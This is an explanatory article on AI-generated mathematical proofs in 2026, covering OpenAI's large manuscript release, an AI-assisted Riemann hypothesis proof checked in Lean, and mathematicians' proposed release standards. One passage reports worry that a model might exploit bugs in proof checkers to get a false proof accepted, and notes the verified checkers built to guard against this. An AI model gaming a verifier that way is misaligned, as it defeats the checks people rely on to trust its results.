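Reading the proofs may be the bigger burden. Lean rejects failed proofs automatically, but an expert must read every proof written in ordinary language. In the third round of First Proof, about 30 experts met for two days to grade 45 proofs. The best systems in that round were usually right, but at a success rate of 1%, the experts would have had to read about a hundred proofs to find a correct one.

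## Did the results of 2026 bear out the companies or the sceptics?

A success rate describes only the models tested at the time, but companies and their critics also argued about what later models would be able to do. By the end of 2026, results had settled several of those arguments. People who expected fast progress were mostly right, and some had underestimated it. The critics had a stronger case when they complained that an announcement claimed more than its evidence supported.

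### Forecasts and what came of them

| When | Who | Forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | a Google researcher | AI is less than a year from helping to crack unsolved research problems | OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 |
| August 2025 | Kevin Buzzard | that forecast is unjustified, and talk of the Riemann hypothesis is "way off" | Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 |
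| October 2025 | Kevin Weil of OpenAI | GPT-5 has solved ten "previously unsolved" problems | the solutions were already in print |
| January 2026 | a survey of the field | no AI has yet solved an open Erdős problem alone | OpenAI's model had done so by May |
| 2026 | Terence Tao | an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | it came in November 2026 |
| 2026 | expert forecasters | a 10% chance that another Millennium problem falls by the end of the year | the Riemann hypothesis fell on 20 November |

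The Google researcher's forecast came true two months before its deadline. There were smaller cases earlier, such as GPT-5 supplying an idea for the solution of Erdős problem 848 in November 2025. On a generous reading, the forecast was already true in July 2025, because AlphaEvolve had found its method for multiplying 4×4 matrices that May.

Buzzard called the forecast unjustified. That is a judgement about the evidence available at the time, so the forecast coming true doesn't refute it. Most people that summer were discussing the Olympiad scores, which Epoch AI thought revealed very little about progress. His objection therefore holds up reasonably well even though the forecast was right. His remark about the Riemann hypothesis was itself a forecast, and it turned out to be wrong when the proof came fifteen months later.

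Weil's claim was also unsupported, but it described the past, so no later success can make it true. Sébastien Bubeck's remark in August 2025 that GPT-5 Pro could prove "new interesting mathematics" is harder to judge. His example didn't show this, because a better bound was already public. A year later, the same remark about OpenAI's models would have understated what they could do.

The January survey fairly described the situation at the time. DeepMind's agent had by then produced only four answers to Erdős problems that seemed new, all of them minor. As a forecast for the rest of the year, the survey would have been wrong by May.

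The last two forecasts in the table appear in Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The 10% came from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whom the Forecasting Research Institute had questioned. One surprise doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong, and they had allowed for a great deal of acceleration. Mathematicians solved one of the Clay institute's seven problems in the 26 years after it named them in 2000, or about a 1% chance in any three months. The forecasters presumably answered after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, so their 10% was about ten times the historical rate. They still did badly on this question. The Brier score, a common scoring rule that squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, gives them a penalty of 0.81, where a 50% forecast would have got 0.25.

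The press could also be too sceptical. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a paper on the distribution of primes by an unreleased version of Claude. The paper was a by-product of a request to tackle the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic wrote that Claude "couldn't resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself". Scientific American's headline, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, was therefore right. But the article's opening also said that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", which nobody could have known at the time. Three months later Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had examined the paper, announced a proof of the hypothesis.

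### The release of 6 October

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an internal model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to a company statement reported by Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

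OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and special cases of another 27% (about 100), as Leech and colleagues reported four days later. The full solutions amount to about 6% of all the problems the model tried. In January, Tao had put the success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent, with the successes overwhelmingly on easy problems. The October list was much harder and included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

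The result that drew the most attention is a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. The complex numbers at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero control how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line, at ½. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved, in 199 pages, that there are none to the right of 7/8. By symmetry there are none to the left of 1/8, so a quarter of the strip is empty.

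The October theorem limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8). When *x* is 10^80, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes, and the limit on the error is roughly 10^70. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to roughly *x*^(1/2), or 10^40. The theorem is therefore much weaker than the hypothesis, but nobody had previously proved a limit of this kind with any exponent below 1. The mathematician Frank Calegari described it as an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

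This theorem has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has rerun. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the library's own definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to misstate the theorem.

Other results are less well supported. Hilbert's tenth problem asks if an algorithm can decide whether any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The version for fractions stayed open, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "arguably" the biggest open problem of its kind. OpenAI's release contains a 62-page proof that deals with it. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues note that nobody had yet confirmed either.

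A chain like that had already broken on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three concerned Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay institute's prize problems. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired fourteen more. The seventeen papers withdrawn or repaired are 2.4% of the 722, but that isn't a reliable error rate, because people had read very little of the material in four days. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

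### How much of it Lean had checked

Several reports said that 42% of the release had a Lean proof, but they differed on what the 42% was a share of. Leech and colleagues give the figure in a list that is mostly about the 372 problems, which would mean 156 problems had a Lean proof. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, gives it as 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. That is 41.7%, and 719 is the number of manuscripts left after the three withdrawals, so the figure is almost certainly a share of manuscripts.

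The French site Actu Alt Plus reported a much lower number in *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. It seems to have confused manuscripts with the families OpenAI sorted them into, apparently one for each problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website that covers part of the release, marks Lean proofs by family. It lists 40 families in theoretical computer science, containing 73 papers. If 162 is a count of families, it is 44% of the 372 families and, at about two papers each, would correspond to some 310 manuscripts, close to the 300 in the other count.

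Lean had checked about two-fifths of the release, and 419 manuscripts had no formal proof of their main result. OpenAI warned in the repository notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". For the results Lean had checked, someone still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that no one had done this yet, and researchers told The Verge that the code did not consistently match the papers.

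The press also confused units in the other direction. Williams wrote in November that OpenAI had released "706 significant results at once", nearly twice the number of problems, evidently because he counted papers as results.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI disclosed more in October than it had for the unit distance proof in May. It published the number of problems attempted, an estimate of the computing used, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. It had also taken advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results.

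OpenAI didn't name the model or list the problems that the model had failed to solve. Reports conflict on the prompts. According to Signal Desk, OpenAI published none, while Leech and colleagues, who link to the repository, found them for ten proofs. Either way, at least 362 of the 372 problems came without a prompt. The critic Gary Marcus fairly objected to the missing method, since "a single prompt" can mean a bare statement of the problem or a page of hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompts for the 2025 Olympiad problems, for example, contained hints. Without the prompts, readers can't check whether the October model was given similar help.

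The list of failures would have been useful to mathematicians as well as to people judging the model. Users of Bloom's site were already posting their failed searches for this reason. OpenAI did not publish its list of more than 3,600 failed attempts, which came from a much stronger model.

Some critics asked for things that OpenAI had already provided. *OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field* (Gonzalez, 2026) opens with experts who expect AI to transform mathematics only if it supplies proofs along with its answers. OpenAI had published a proof for every result it claimed. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained that the company had not shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. He was right about the selection, but OpenAI's announcement had promised statistics on the number of attempts, and those give a failure rate of about 91%.

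### What mathematicians said about it

Headlines tended to present the release as a contest. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, compared mathematicians' likely anxiety with what software engineers had been feeling for months. The New York Times report, which The Straits Times reprinted as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), opened with Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University saying that a human who had produced one of the proofs would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

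The mathematicians' statements were, if anything, more emphatic than the headlines. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) began collecting them two days after the release, giving each mathematician's name but not their rank or university. Tim Santens had thought the partial Riemann result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric space with another, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

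Xiaolei Wu went through the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in his field. He had tried one of them many times with ChatGPT, without success. Wu had expected such a day to come, but about a year later. His experience shows how judging AI by the public models can lead people to underestimate it, as happened at the 2025 Olympiad. He also noticed that some people still insisted that the problems solved in their fields were not important. That may be true of a few of the 372, but it can't be true of the list as a whole, because 90 of its entries are from the top 500.

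A result can deserve a Fields Medal for its conclusion even if it contains few new ideas. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University told The Verge that the results used existing techniques in ingenious ways. Signal Desk found this encouraging because it suggests that more problems are within reach than experts had thought. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on the originality of the Riemann paper, though the paper does prove a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples are removed.

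Most of the anger was about the work the release created for other people. Buzzard said that a mathematician who wants to use one of the unchecked results must read a paper that may be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a formal proof. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said that the write-up closest to his expertise made little sense on a quick reading. Wilton found that the papers varied wildly in quality and expected checking them to take months.

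A rough calculation supports him. Grading each proof in the third round of First Proof took about one and a third days of expert time. At that rate, the 419 manuscripts without a formal main result would need about 560 days. The real figure must be much higher, because the First Proof problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, and some of OpenAI's papers are many times longer. Finding the results was cheap by comparison. Leech and colleagues guess "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost the same, the whole run of 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

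OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs and to fund workshops and conferences on the results, which would pay for some of this work. Money will not help much with the loss of open problems, which mathematicians use to measure progress and doctoral students use as research topics. Researchers told The Verge that the release had wiped out colleagues' grant proposals, and Henry Bradford feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Wilton said that if OpenAI wanted to destroy the mathematical community, the release was "a great way" to do it. None of these complaints would make sense if the results were hype.

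### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on Friday 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in a note on his website. He and Tristan Buckmaster released their unforced Navier–Stokes proof the same day. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote. This was modest wording rather than hype, given that he had published 17 million lines of code to support the claim.

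The mathematician Kit Yates reported the news the same afternoon in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), adding "Huge news, if true". That caution was right at the time but out of date within hours. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which records that all 175,187 modules of the code had compiled by 16:43 UTC. An independently written checker accepted the complete proof at 19:05, after running for about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but the checking programs, not the model, produced the verdicts. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got an identical export of the proof.

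The checks also dealt with a doubt about Lean left over from July, when a bug had led it to accept a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people had begun to worry that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He has never seen a model try this unless someone asked it to.

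The Lean community blog reports that con-leche and a similar proof checker both accepted Alpöge's proof. Each checker comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched, word for word, the statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Lean's library, which specialists had vetted long before. Together, these checks give stronger assurance that the proof is correct than a journal's referees could have.

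TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) still had "may" in its headline a few days later, after the Lean community had certified the proof. Headlines also disagreed about who deserved credit. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credited AI alone, while Williams's title credited an Anthropic mathematician. Alpöge's account supports neither. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the search in an easier setting and then steered it to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Under Epoch AI's labels this would be "human + AI". The proof therefore refutes the view that AI could not help with the Riemann hypothesis for decades, but it doesn't show that a model could have found the proof without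 a number theorist to steer it.

Commentary about what the proof means for AI in general went much further than the evidence. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) said that it "changes everything". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, said people had named the hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that possibility seriously but points out that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone can't show which view is right.

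### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary language. Romero reports that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" and that it passed 250,000 pages, which would take about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

One of the sceptics' older questions, whether models can do more than recombine what people already know, remains open. In March 2026 Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between fields that had seemed separate. Lean can confirm that the theorem is true, but it cannot pick out a new idea from 17 million lines of code. Nicholas Williams, one of the mathematicians who reacted to the October release, writes that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains ideas that will work elsewhere.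 Williams also wrote that the end goal "must always be human understanding", and by that measure the work on the Riemann hypothesis has barely started.

If Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft proof holds up, the first explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis is true will have come from a person rather than from Claude's proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced that Masullo had a 900-page draft, written without any help from AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier but had not finished writing it up. Mathematicians were still working through the draft on 24 November, and long proofs of famous conjectures often turn out to have gaps.

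## What do mathematicians now ask of such an announcement?

In 1993 the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed rules that would have delayed the news of Masullo's draft and of nearly every AI proof since 2025. Their article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* was about results announced without full proofs, a practice they associated with theoretical physics. They wanted authors to label such work as speculative and to call a claim a conjecture until someone had proved it. They also wanted journals to print an announcement only as the summary of a full paper already accepted for publication. They argued that whoever eventually supplied the proof should get a large share of the credit, because others have little reason to do that slow work if all the credit goes to the person who made the claim.

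One of their examples was William Thurston, a Fields medallist who had announced a sweeping theorem about three-dimensional spaces and never published the full proof. Thurston replied the next year in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. In the 1970s he had proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and written up the proofs. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject. Some thought he would soon have solved its main problems, and newcomers found his papers hard to follow. He concluded that mathematicians want understanding from each other more than answers, so in his next subject he put his time into lectures, notes and students.

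Jaffe and Quinn feared claims without proofs. An AI company can now publish a complete proof, checked in Lean, that nobody understands, and Thurston's experience suggests that this could drive mathematicians out of a field too. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, sides with Thurston and argues that the theorems and proofs machines now produce were always "the residue of the work, not its product".

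Mathematicians have therefore asked AI companies both for the evidence behind a claim and for help in understanding the result.

### A record with a waiting room

Terence Tao's public wiki page on what AI has contributed to the Erdős problems opens with a list of warnings. The problems differ enormously in difficulty, so solving one is little evidence of general ability. A problem may be labelled "open" only because nobody has searched properly for a solution, and its wording may contain a loophole that makes it easy. A Lean proof may rest on a faulty statement. People report successes more often than failures. A correct solution may also be too slight for a journal, or lack things a human author normally adds, such as an explanation of how the argument relates to earlier work.

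The record groups results by what the AI did, with separate categories for solutions that a model produced, solutions that turned out to have a match in the literature, work that people and models did together, literature searches, and translations of known proofs into Lean. A new claim stays under "pending assessment" until somebody has examined it.

The waiting stage is probably the most useful part. News reports tend to describe a problem as either solved or not solved, but at Christmas 2025 problem 333 went from "solved" to "solved in 1977" within hours. If a claim is first listed as pending, nobody has to retract anything when an old paper turns up. Sorting results by type also helps. The ten results in Kevin Weil's post of October 2025 belong with the literature searches, and if they had been listed there, nobody could have mistaken them for discoveries.

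Companies don't have to follow the wiki's categories. The wiki's influence comes from people who use it as a source, as Scientific American did for its count of about 100 problems that AI tools had helped to settle.

### The Leiden Declaration

About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at Leiden University in September 2025. A smaller working group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The group included Rodrigo Ochigame, who criticised OpenAI's secrecy over the unit distance proof. The declaration appeared on 2 June, thirteen days after that proof, and describes the technology as of May.

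The working group lists five threats to mathematics, one of which is the way companies announce results. Companies publicise results in press releases and blog posts, often with no research paper, "on market timelines" and before other mathematicians can evaluate them. The group expects this to exaggerate what the tool did and hide the earlier human work that made the result possible. It also objects to companies using success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of their products' general reasoning. OpenAI's blog post on the unit distance proof, which went on to discuss biology, medicine and engineering, is a fair example of what the group objects to.

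The longest list of recommendations is for individual mathematicians. It includes the following:

- Papers should have a section that discloses the tools and computing power behind them.
- Human authors remain responsible for every argument and citation, and only humans get credit.
- Authors should actively look for the sources that made a result possible. If they can't attribute an idea properly, they should say so in the paper.
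- Mathematicians should support serious science journalism and explain AI results in their own subfields, because outsiders can't judge how deep or difficult a result is.

Professional societies should insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as supplements. They might also require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. The declaration asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues.

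Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the group's advice to governments points out that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, and recommends that officials consult experts instead of relying on press releases or popular reporting. Weil's post shows where that incentive can lead. But officials can also underestimate progress, and one who took the heading as a reason to discount the companies' claims in June would have been badly surprised by September. Asking experts would have helped less than the group implies, since Kevin Buzzard and the forecasters questioned about the Millennium problems also expected slower progress.

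The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* isn't legally binding, though it has a good deal of moral weight. Individuals can sign it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Journals and societies could turn its advice into rules, but companies can publish on their own websites without going through a journal. The working group concedes that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

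*The Leiden Declaration*, a critical essay on Substack, argues that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that attempts to preserve a culture unchanged through a big technological shift usually fail. This is a reasonable objection to the rule that only humans can receive credit, which some mathematicians already reject, but it is a much weaker objection to disclosure and attribution. Readers need to know what the model did and whose ideas it used, whatever the culture, and the essay itself calls for new standards of attribution.

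### Twenty-five Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians use them to measure how well they understand a subject. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, and other people then spent years simplifying it for textbooks. The medallists fear that companies mass-producing solutions without that insight "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

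The medallists complain that companies often release solutions in a rush, with no time to write them up properly, isolate what is new in the method, or cite earlier work. They ask only that mathematicians, companies and society address the issues urgently, and set no standard for judging a company's announcements. Tao regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely.

The statement attracted more than 7,200 signatures in five days. Tao's signature was notable because he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, and he now called the video "that infamous advertisement".

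Tim Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the statement but did not sign it. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that his main objection was to the claim that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Some mathematicians seek understanding to help them solve problems, and others solve problems to help them understand. Gowers is closer to the first group and did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues that their temperament was wrong. He also worried about a bitter split in the profession.

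He still gave the medallists one of their best illustrations. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began looking at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are 6 and 6. He found that repeating this with the *n*th powers always leads to a constant row, in which every number is 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This didn't get him any closer to proving Fermat's theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials much better. A child who could have asked a chatbot for the proof might have missed this.

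Mathematicians who hold these different views disagree about the worth of a proof that nobody can follow. At Gowers's end of the spectrum, learning that the Riemann hypothesis is true would be a large part of what people wanted, so a company that announced such a proof would have delivered something. Mathematicians at the other end would think it had delivered very little until a person could explain the proof. Both groups can agree that the announcement should make clear whether anyone can explain it.

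In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great skill and attracted large rewards, but which nobody misses now that satellite navigation has made the skill unnecessary.

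The point about undigested theorems is strong. A mathematician who cites a theorem without reading its proof relies on somebody else having read it, and Lean can now check the proof instead. The comparison with navigation is weaker. Sailors don't need to know how the satellites work, but engineers do, and they can repair or improve the system. Nobody yet understands a proof like the one of the Riemann hypothesis well enough to do the same. Nguyen's employer also competes in the race that the medallists complain about, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

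Proofs and Prompts published a reply by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, alongside Nguyen's. Doğan thought the medallists had been too easy on their own profession. He granted that companies have different goals, but wrote that universities have spent decades judging mathematicians by how many papers they produce, so it is odd to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. He wanted the most eminent people in the field to use the occasion to change how it hands out rewards.

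Some of them took this up six weeks later, at an October summit where 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended that universities change their incentives as the value of different kinds of work shifts. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) also recommends recognizing large collaborations and creating publication formats that include databases and exposition. Departments could act on its hiring suggestions immediately. A young mathematician who spent a year explaining one of OpenAI's proofs might then get a job because of that work, much as Jaffe and Quinn had wanted for people who completed other people's claims.

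### The advisory group

The medallists' statement contained no requirements, but OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. On 21 September, ten days after the statement, AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the group's nine members, who include Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood, Ravi Vakil, the physicist Edward Witten and Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who had signed the statement. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large batch of results that the company said it already had.

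Many people doubted that a group with this origin could be independent. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, answered that no company pays the members, that OpenAI had not contacted all of them, and that they have signed only the usual confidentiality terms. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton gives them legal and technical help. He conceded that nine people can't represent the whole profession, that companies are free to ignore the advice, and that they will try to spin it. But he had signed a statement calling on companies to address these problems, and he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse the first chance to talk to one. He added that refusing would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".

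The members have some ties to the companies. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models and free use of its Pro models, though OpenAI has never paid him. He and Wood were among the nine experts OpenAI asked to comment on the unit distance proof. Nikhil Srivastava helps run First Proof, which takes donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. These ties don't seem to have softened the group's advice, which begins with a request that the companies stop what they are doing.

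Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, wondered what the advice was for, since companies that cared about academic standards could easily have hired mathematicians to explain them. OpenAI had hired several, including Mark Sellke, whose careful wording Weil did not preserve. But it had lacked a public standard, written by people it didn't employ, that outsiders could use to judge its next release.

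AGMAI published that standard on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group had received more than 600 replies to a survey about OpenAI's unpublished results, and says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and respondents chose to take part, so the survey is better evidence of the views of concerned mathematicians than of the profession as a whole.

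The group first recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other researchers cannot use. It doubts that they will, so it also sets rules for those that continue. The rules depend on whether a person understands the proof, not on whether an AI wrote it. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the old customs apply, and that person should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it. The unit distance proof, which fits in a few pages, would probably fall into this category.

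If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should do the following when it releases the result:

1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model came up with the ideas independently. Have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
2. Deposit the results promptly in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of later changes. Avoid using the release to promote models.
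3. For each result, publish the name of the model, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
4. Formalise the proofs as far as possible, and include a separate file with the statement, so that Lean's Comparator tool can check that the proof matches it. Where this would take too long, state clearly how much Lean has checked.
5. Document how AI came to be used on each problem. With a large release, add a document that covers all the results and explains how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

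Each item addresses a complaint about an earlier announcement. The rule on citing ideas would have applied to the August dispute over OpenAI's ball-packing and group theory papers, because it holds whether or not the model had seen the earlier work. The rule on failures lets outsiders compare successes with the total number of attempts, which they previously couldn't do.

The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding the results, in proportion to their importance and complexity. It wants non-profit institutions that already distribute research funding to decide who gets the money, rather than the companies or the advisory group. In a Spanish summary, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, Alonso (2026) mentions grants and conferences as examples, and reports that the group also called for fair access to the technology so that science doesn't split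 into tiers.

Early reactions were favourable. The mathematician Matteo Capucci liked that the group first invited the companies not to do it at all. Capucci (2026) also picked out the argument that the companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. In an update to his blog post *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University praised the call for companies to publish how they get their results.

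OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and wrote that it had drawn on the group's advice in publishing them. In the same post it rejected the group's first request, saying it was "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics" to build tools that would advance the field.

### Refusing AI altogether

Some mathematicians go further and keep AI out of their own work. Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, told the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications (IMA), a British society, that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI, just as he wouldn't want AI to educate his children. He also generally avoids reading AI-written text, according to the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. He was describing a personal choice. The Leiden working group comes closer to a general appeal when it asks mathematicians to consider whether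 to use such tools "at all" and to accept that protecting their values may mean getting results later.

The case for refusing to use AI tools is that using them funds the AI race and gives companies ideas to train on. Refusal also keeps the work of thinking with people, which Thurston and the medallists value. The usual objection is practical. Claudia Alfes, Thomas Nikolaus and Andreas Thom, three mathematicians working in Germany, argue that blanket bans would not stop AI permanently and might lead people to hide their use of it, or shift that use to other research communities. Thom has some reason to be wary of AI, since OpenAI's group theory proof in August relied on ideas from one of his papers.

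Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, propose nine principles instead of a ban. Two go beyond the advisory group's release rules. Companies should protect unpublished research by default, and nobody with privileged access to other people's research information should exploit it. The paper dates from 15 September, a week after the dispute over whether OpenAI's model could have learned from Tristan Buckmaster's drafts. A company could follow all the release rules and still leave that question open, because the rules cover disclosure of the prompts and the reasoning behind a result but not of the training data.

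### Two announcements marked

The table applies the advisory group's requirements to Weil's October 2025 post about GPT-5 and to OpenAI's release a year later. The marks for the post cover what Weil published at the time, not the careful paper that followed in November.

| Requirement | GPT-5 post, October 2025 | OpenAI release, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model that outsiders can use | **Met.** GPT-5 was available to the public | **Unmet.** The model was internal |
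| Cite the work behind the ideas | **Unmet.** Published papers contained all ten answers, and the post presented them as new | **Partly met.** OpenAI promised to improve the citations in future releases |
| Write up each proof readably | **Unmet.** There was no write-up | **Partly met.** Every result has a paper, but readers found the quality very uneven |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | **Unmet.** It was a post on X, which Weil deleted | **Partly met.** The repository records revisions, but OpenAI runs it |
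| Avoid marketing | **Unmet.** An executive credited his company's product with discoveries it had not made | **Partly met.** OpenAI launched no product with it, but wrote that it was working to release the model |
| Publish the model's name, prompts, reasoning, time and cost | **Partly met.** The post named the model and gave nothing else | **Partly met.** OpenAI summarised the reasoning for ten results and gave an average for computing, but did not name the model |
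| Formalise as far as possible and state the status | **Unmet.** There was nothing in Lean | **Partly met.** About 300 manuscripts had their main result in Lean, but the code did not always match the papers |
| Explain how the problems were chosen | **Unmet.** The post did not mention that the search covered the whole open list | **Unmet.** OpenAI did not explain the selection |
| Give the number of failures | **Unmet.** The post gave only successes | **Met.** The model tried about 4,000 problems and OpenAI claimed results on 372 |
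| Pay for human understanding, through non-profits | **Unmet.** OpenAI offered nothing | **Partly met.** It promised workshops and conferences, but had not yet given details |

The post meets one of the ten requirements and partly meets another. This score is harsher than the post deserves, because nobody had written the requirements in 2025 and three of them hardly apply to a literature search. The ten proofs were already in papers that people had read, so they needed no new write-up, Lean code or workshop funding.

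The rule on citations would have prevented the mistake. Weil would have had to list the earlier work behind each of the ten solutions, and he would have found that this work already contained the solutions, so he could not have called the problems "previously unsolved". The other rules would mostly have slowed him down, which might also have been enough to prevent the mistake.

The later release does much better, meeting one requirement fully and seven partly. The older post scores higher only on the first row, because anyone could run GPT-5. Some of the "partly" marks reflect a conflict within the standard. The group wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but formalising and rewriting 722 manuscripts first would delay them for months. OpenAI chose speed, which the rules allow if the company clearly labels what Lean has not checked. *OpenAI Math Collection* marks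 the families of results that have Lean code, so readers can tell roughly which papers to treat with caution. The mismatches between code and papers are harder to excuse, because a reader who sees that label will assume the two agree.

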